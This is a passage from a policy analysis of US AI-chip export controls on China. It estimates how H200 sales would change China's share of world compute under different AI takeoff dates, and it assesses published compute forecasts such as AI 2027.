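A country can also raise its research capacity without new chips, by serving fewer users. Dean projected that the leading company would spend 35% of its compute on research experiments in late 2027, up from 4% in 2024, while the share serving customers would fall from 33% to 13%. Many experiments are small enough to run on older chips.

Dean estimated that about 20% of China's compute went to developing advanced AI in late 2024 and expected 90% by the end of 2027. This 4.5-fold increase would make up for about 18 months of dilution at the recent turnover rate. But American companies can also shift their compute. Dean expected Google to go from 30% to 90%, a threefold increase, so China would gain only 1.5× on Google, which makes up for about five months of dilution.

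The gain is also available only once, because a country can't put more than all its chips into research. It may be smaller than Dean assumed, too, because a company that already does mostly research has less compute left to move into it. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for research rather than for training or running its public models. That figure is hard to compare with Dean's 4%, which covers only experiments, not other development work.

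Old chips are less suited to running the AI researchers themselves, which depends mainly on memory bandwidth. Dean expected the leading company to use specialised chips for this, each with 200 times the H100's bandwidth. He calculated that 6% of the company's compute would be enough to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. A country with older chips and no specialised ones would need to use a much larger share of its stock to match that.

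### How long loosened controls matter

Chips sold under a loosened control lose relative weight just as grandfathered ones do. The table shows how much three deliveries of H200s would add to China's share of world compute, under the same growth assumptions as before. The figures exclude losses and assume that the chips would otherwise have gone to buyers elsewhere. The two larger deliveries come from McGuire's scenario of three million chips in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027.

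| Delivery | When the last chip arrives | Mid-2028 | Start of 2030 | Start of 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, by the end of 2026 | 1.1 points | 0.3 | 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| 3 million in 2026 | 5.7 points | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 million in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027 | 5.6 points | 3.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Two years of large sales would nearly double China's share, from 4.1% to 7.9%, if the takeoff came in mid-2028, but would add only half a percentage point if it came in 2032. Anyone who considers H200 sales dangerous is therefore implicitly expecting an early takeoff, or continued and growing sales. Sales would have to grow quickly to keep their effect. In McGuire's scenario, three million H200s would be 9% of Nvidia's output in 2026, but 4.5 million would be only 3% in 2027.

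The actual effect is much smaller than in any row of the table, because Chinese companies had received few licensed H200s when Nvidia stopped shipping them.

But chips can have effects that outlast their share of the world total. The Carnegie Endowment argued that an advantage in chips compounds, because more chips lead to better products, which earn revenue that pays for more research. A Chinese company that used H200s in 2026 to develop better training methods would keep the methods after the chips had become a negligible part of that total. The same leaks that help Chinese companies keep up with American ones would eventually spread those methods to everyone, so this benefit would fade too. Nobody seems to have measured how fast.

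### Whether controls speed up Chinese production

The case against selling AI chips to China starts from China's shortage of them. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21–49 times as much of the computing power made in 2026 as China would. Unlimited H200 sales would cut this to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, and Chinese developers could build training clusters as powerful as American ones for about 50% more money.

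The Institute for Progress argued that these chips would add to Chinese production without replacing any of it, because Chinese factories couldn't meet demand and Beijing would make companies buy domestic chips anyway. McGuire calculated that three million H200s, split equally among four Chinese companies, would let each build a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest one operating in December 2025. His think tank, CFR, argued that chip controls are the only US policy that can slow China's AI progress.

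The 21–49× range overstates the actual advantage because it assumes no smuggling. China got about 6% of new compute in 2026, counting smuggled chips and graphics cards. If the United States got 72%, the same as its share of sales since 2022, it got about 12 times as much as China.

Supporters of sales reply that a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, said on a podcast in April that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, made a similar argument. In January, Kessler, the US export-control chief, said controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, according to Financial Express.

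After the US allowed H20 sales again in August 2025, China banned its companies from buying Nvidia products in September. ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, concluded in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) that the American ban had been doing what Beijing wanted by reserving the Chinese market for domestic firms.

Domestic chips have gained ground. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites Huang as saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 90% before the controls to 50% in 2025. Huawei was on course to take the largest share in 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Controls could most plausibly help Huawei through software. Developers who can't get Nvidia chips have to work on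 Huawei's, where they find faults and help fix them, which makes the chips better for the next user.

Chinese AI developers have been slow to move away from Western chips. Blablová and Rahman found that developers trained over 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware. Patel and colleagues reported that DeepSeek still answered most requests on Western chips in 2025.

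Which side has the better argument depends largely on when the takeoff happens. At the 2026 rate, Chinese factories would make about 1.8 million H100e between the end of 2026 and mid-2028. Even if American sales ended all of that production, McGuire's 7.5 million H200s would leave China with far more compute for a takeoff in 2028. For a takeoff at the start of 2032, the same sales would add only half a percentage point to China's share, while an early Chinese recovery would be adding about two points a year. If the sales delayed that recovery by just three months, their net effect would be to reduce China's share.

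Sales probably would not cause even a three-month delay, though. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its main programmes to support Chinese chipmakers years before the controls. The events of 2025 and 2026 also count against ITIF's conclusion. The US allowed sales of the H20 and then the H200, but Beijing kept the market protected by restricting imports itself. If Beijing decides how many foreign chips come in, US permission does little to weaken Huawei and also does less harm than its critics feared.

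Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a split in Chinese opinion between those who want to buy the best available GPUs so that Chinese AI doesn't fall behind and those who put self-reliance first. A company that needs chips this year and a government that wants an independent industry in ten years could both be acting sensibly.

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated controls on technology exports to the Soviet bloc, which delayed their rivals but didn't stop them from acquiring the technology, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. A similar delay in AI would matter a lot if the decisive period of the takeoff fell within it, and very little otherwise.

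AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes, as a compromise, that the United States sell China chips no better than the best China can make in commercial quantities, and set the number of chips by the size of the US lead in total compute. In the share equation, the limit on the number amounts to a cap on China's flow share. To hold China near 5% of world compute, the US would have to keep China's flow share from all sources, including smuggling, at about 5% for two or three years. A fixed number of chips would keep it there for one year at most, because the world total changes so fast.

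### How published scenarios treated the delay

AI 2027's compute forecast contained no delay, because Dean expected China's share of world compute to stay almost constant. He estimated that Chinese companies and their partners used 14% at the end of 2024 and would use about 13% at the end of 2027. He thought weakly enforced controls, smuggling and growing domestic production would make up for the lost purchases.

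By the share equation, China keeps a constant share of world compute only if it gets the same share of new compute. Dean expected the world to make 25 million H100e in 2026, and 13% of that is 3.3 million. China probably got about two million, so its compute grew more slowly than in Dean's scenario. World compute grew faster than in the scenario, with a stock now projected to reach 53 million H100e at the end of 2026, compared with the 40 million he forecast.

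Readers instead criticised the forecast's section on chip production for saying almost nothing about China, although Huawei had introduced a system of 384 linked accelerators just after AI 2027 came out. One reader estimated that Huawei had enough imported parts for 1.1 million 910Cs. Dean did mention Chinese production in his section on who owns the chips, but he gave no figure for stored parts.

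Leaving out the stored parts hardly changed the result. At 0.79 H100e each, 1.1 million 910Cs add up to about 870,000 H100e, less than 1% of the 100 million that Dean expected worldwide at the end of 2027. He also excluded the H20, which falls below his minimum speed for an AI chip, but this left out even less computing power. The forecast's larger error was overestimating China's share.

In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project argued that China's share of AI compute would stay at about 15% through 2027. It calculated that the controls made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which were also spending about a quarter as much on chips as American companies. If enforcement stayed weak, it expected a slight American lead in 2027 that would shrink to almost nothing by 2030. With strict enforcement, it expected the lead to last until 2035 or later. China's share has fallen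 since then, which is closer to the outcome expected under strict enforcement, although smuggling continued on a large scale.

*Compute Forecast*, part of the Europe 2031 scenario about Europe's position in AI, reports that the AI Futures Project later assumed China would have 11% of AI compute in 2026 and nearly 16% by the end of the decade. To reach that level, China's share of newly added compute would have to rise from about 6% in 2026 to more than 16% within four years. Such a rise is unlikely before 2030, because Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's output through 2028.

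Europe 2031 considers 11% plausible because Epoch AI's database of chip owners puts China's share of compute at 11.5% in gigawatts. But Chinese companies use older and less efficient chips, so their share of electricity use is larger than their share of computing capacity. In H100e, the same database put China's share at just over 5% at the end of 2025. A scenario that starts from the share of electricity therefore begins with about twice as much Chinese computing capacity as one that starts from H100e.
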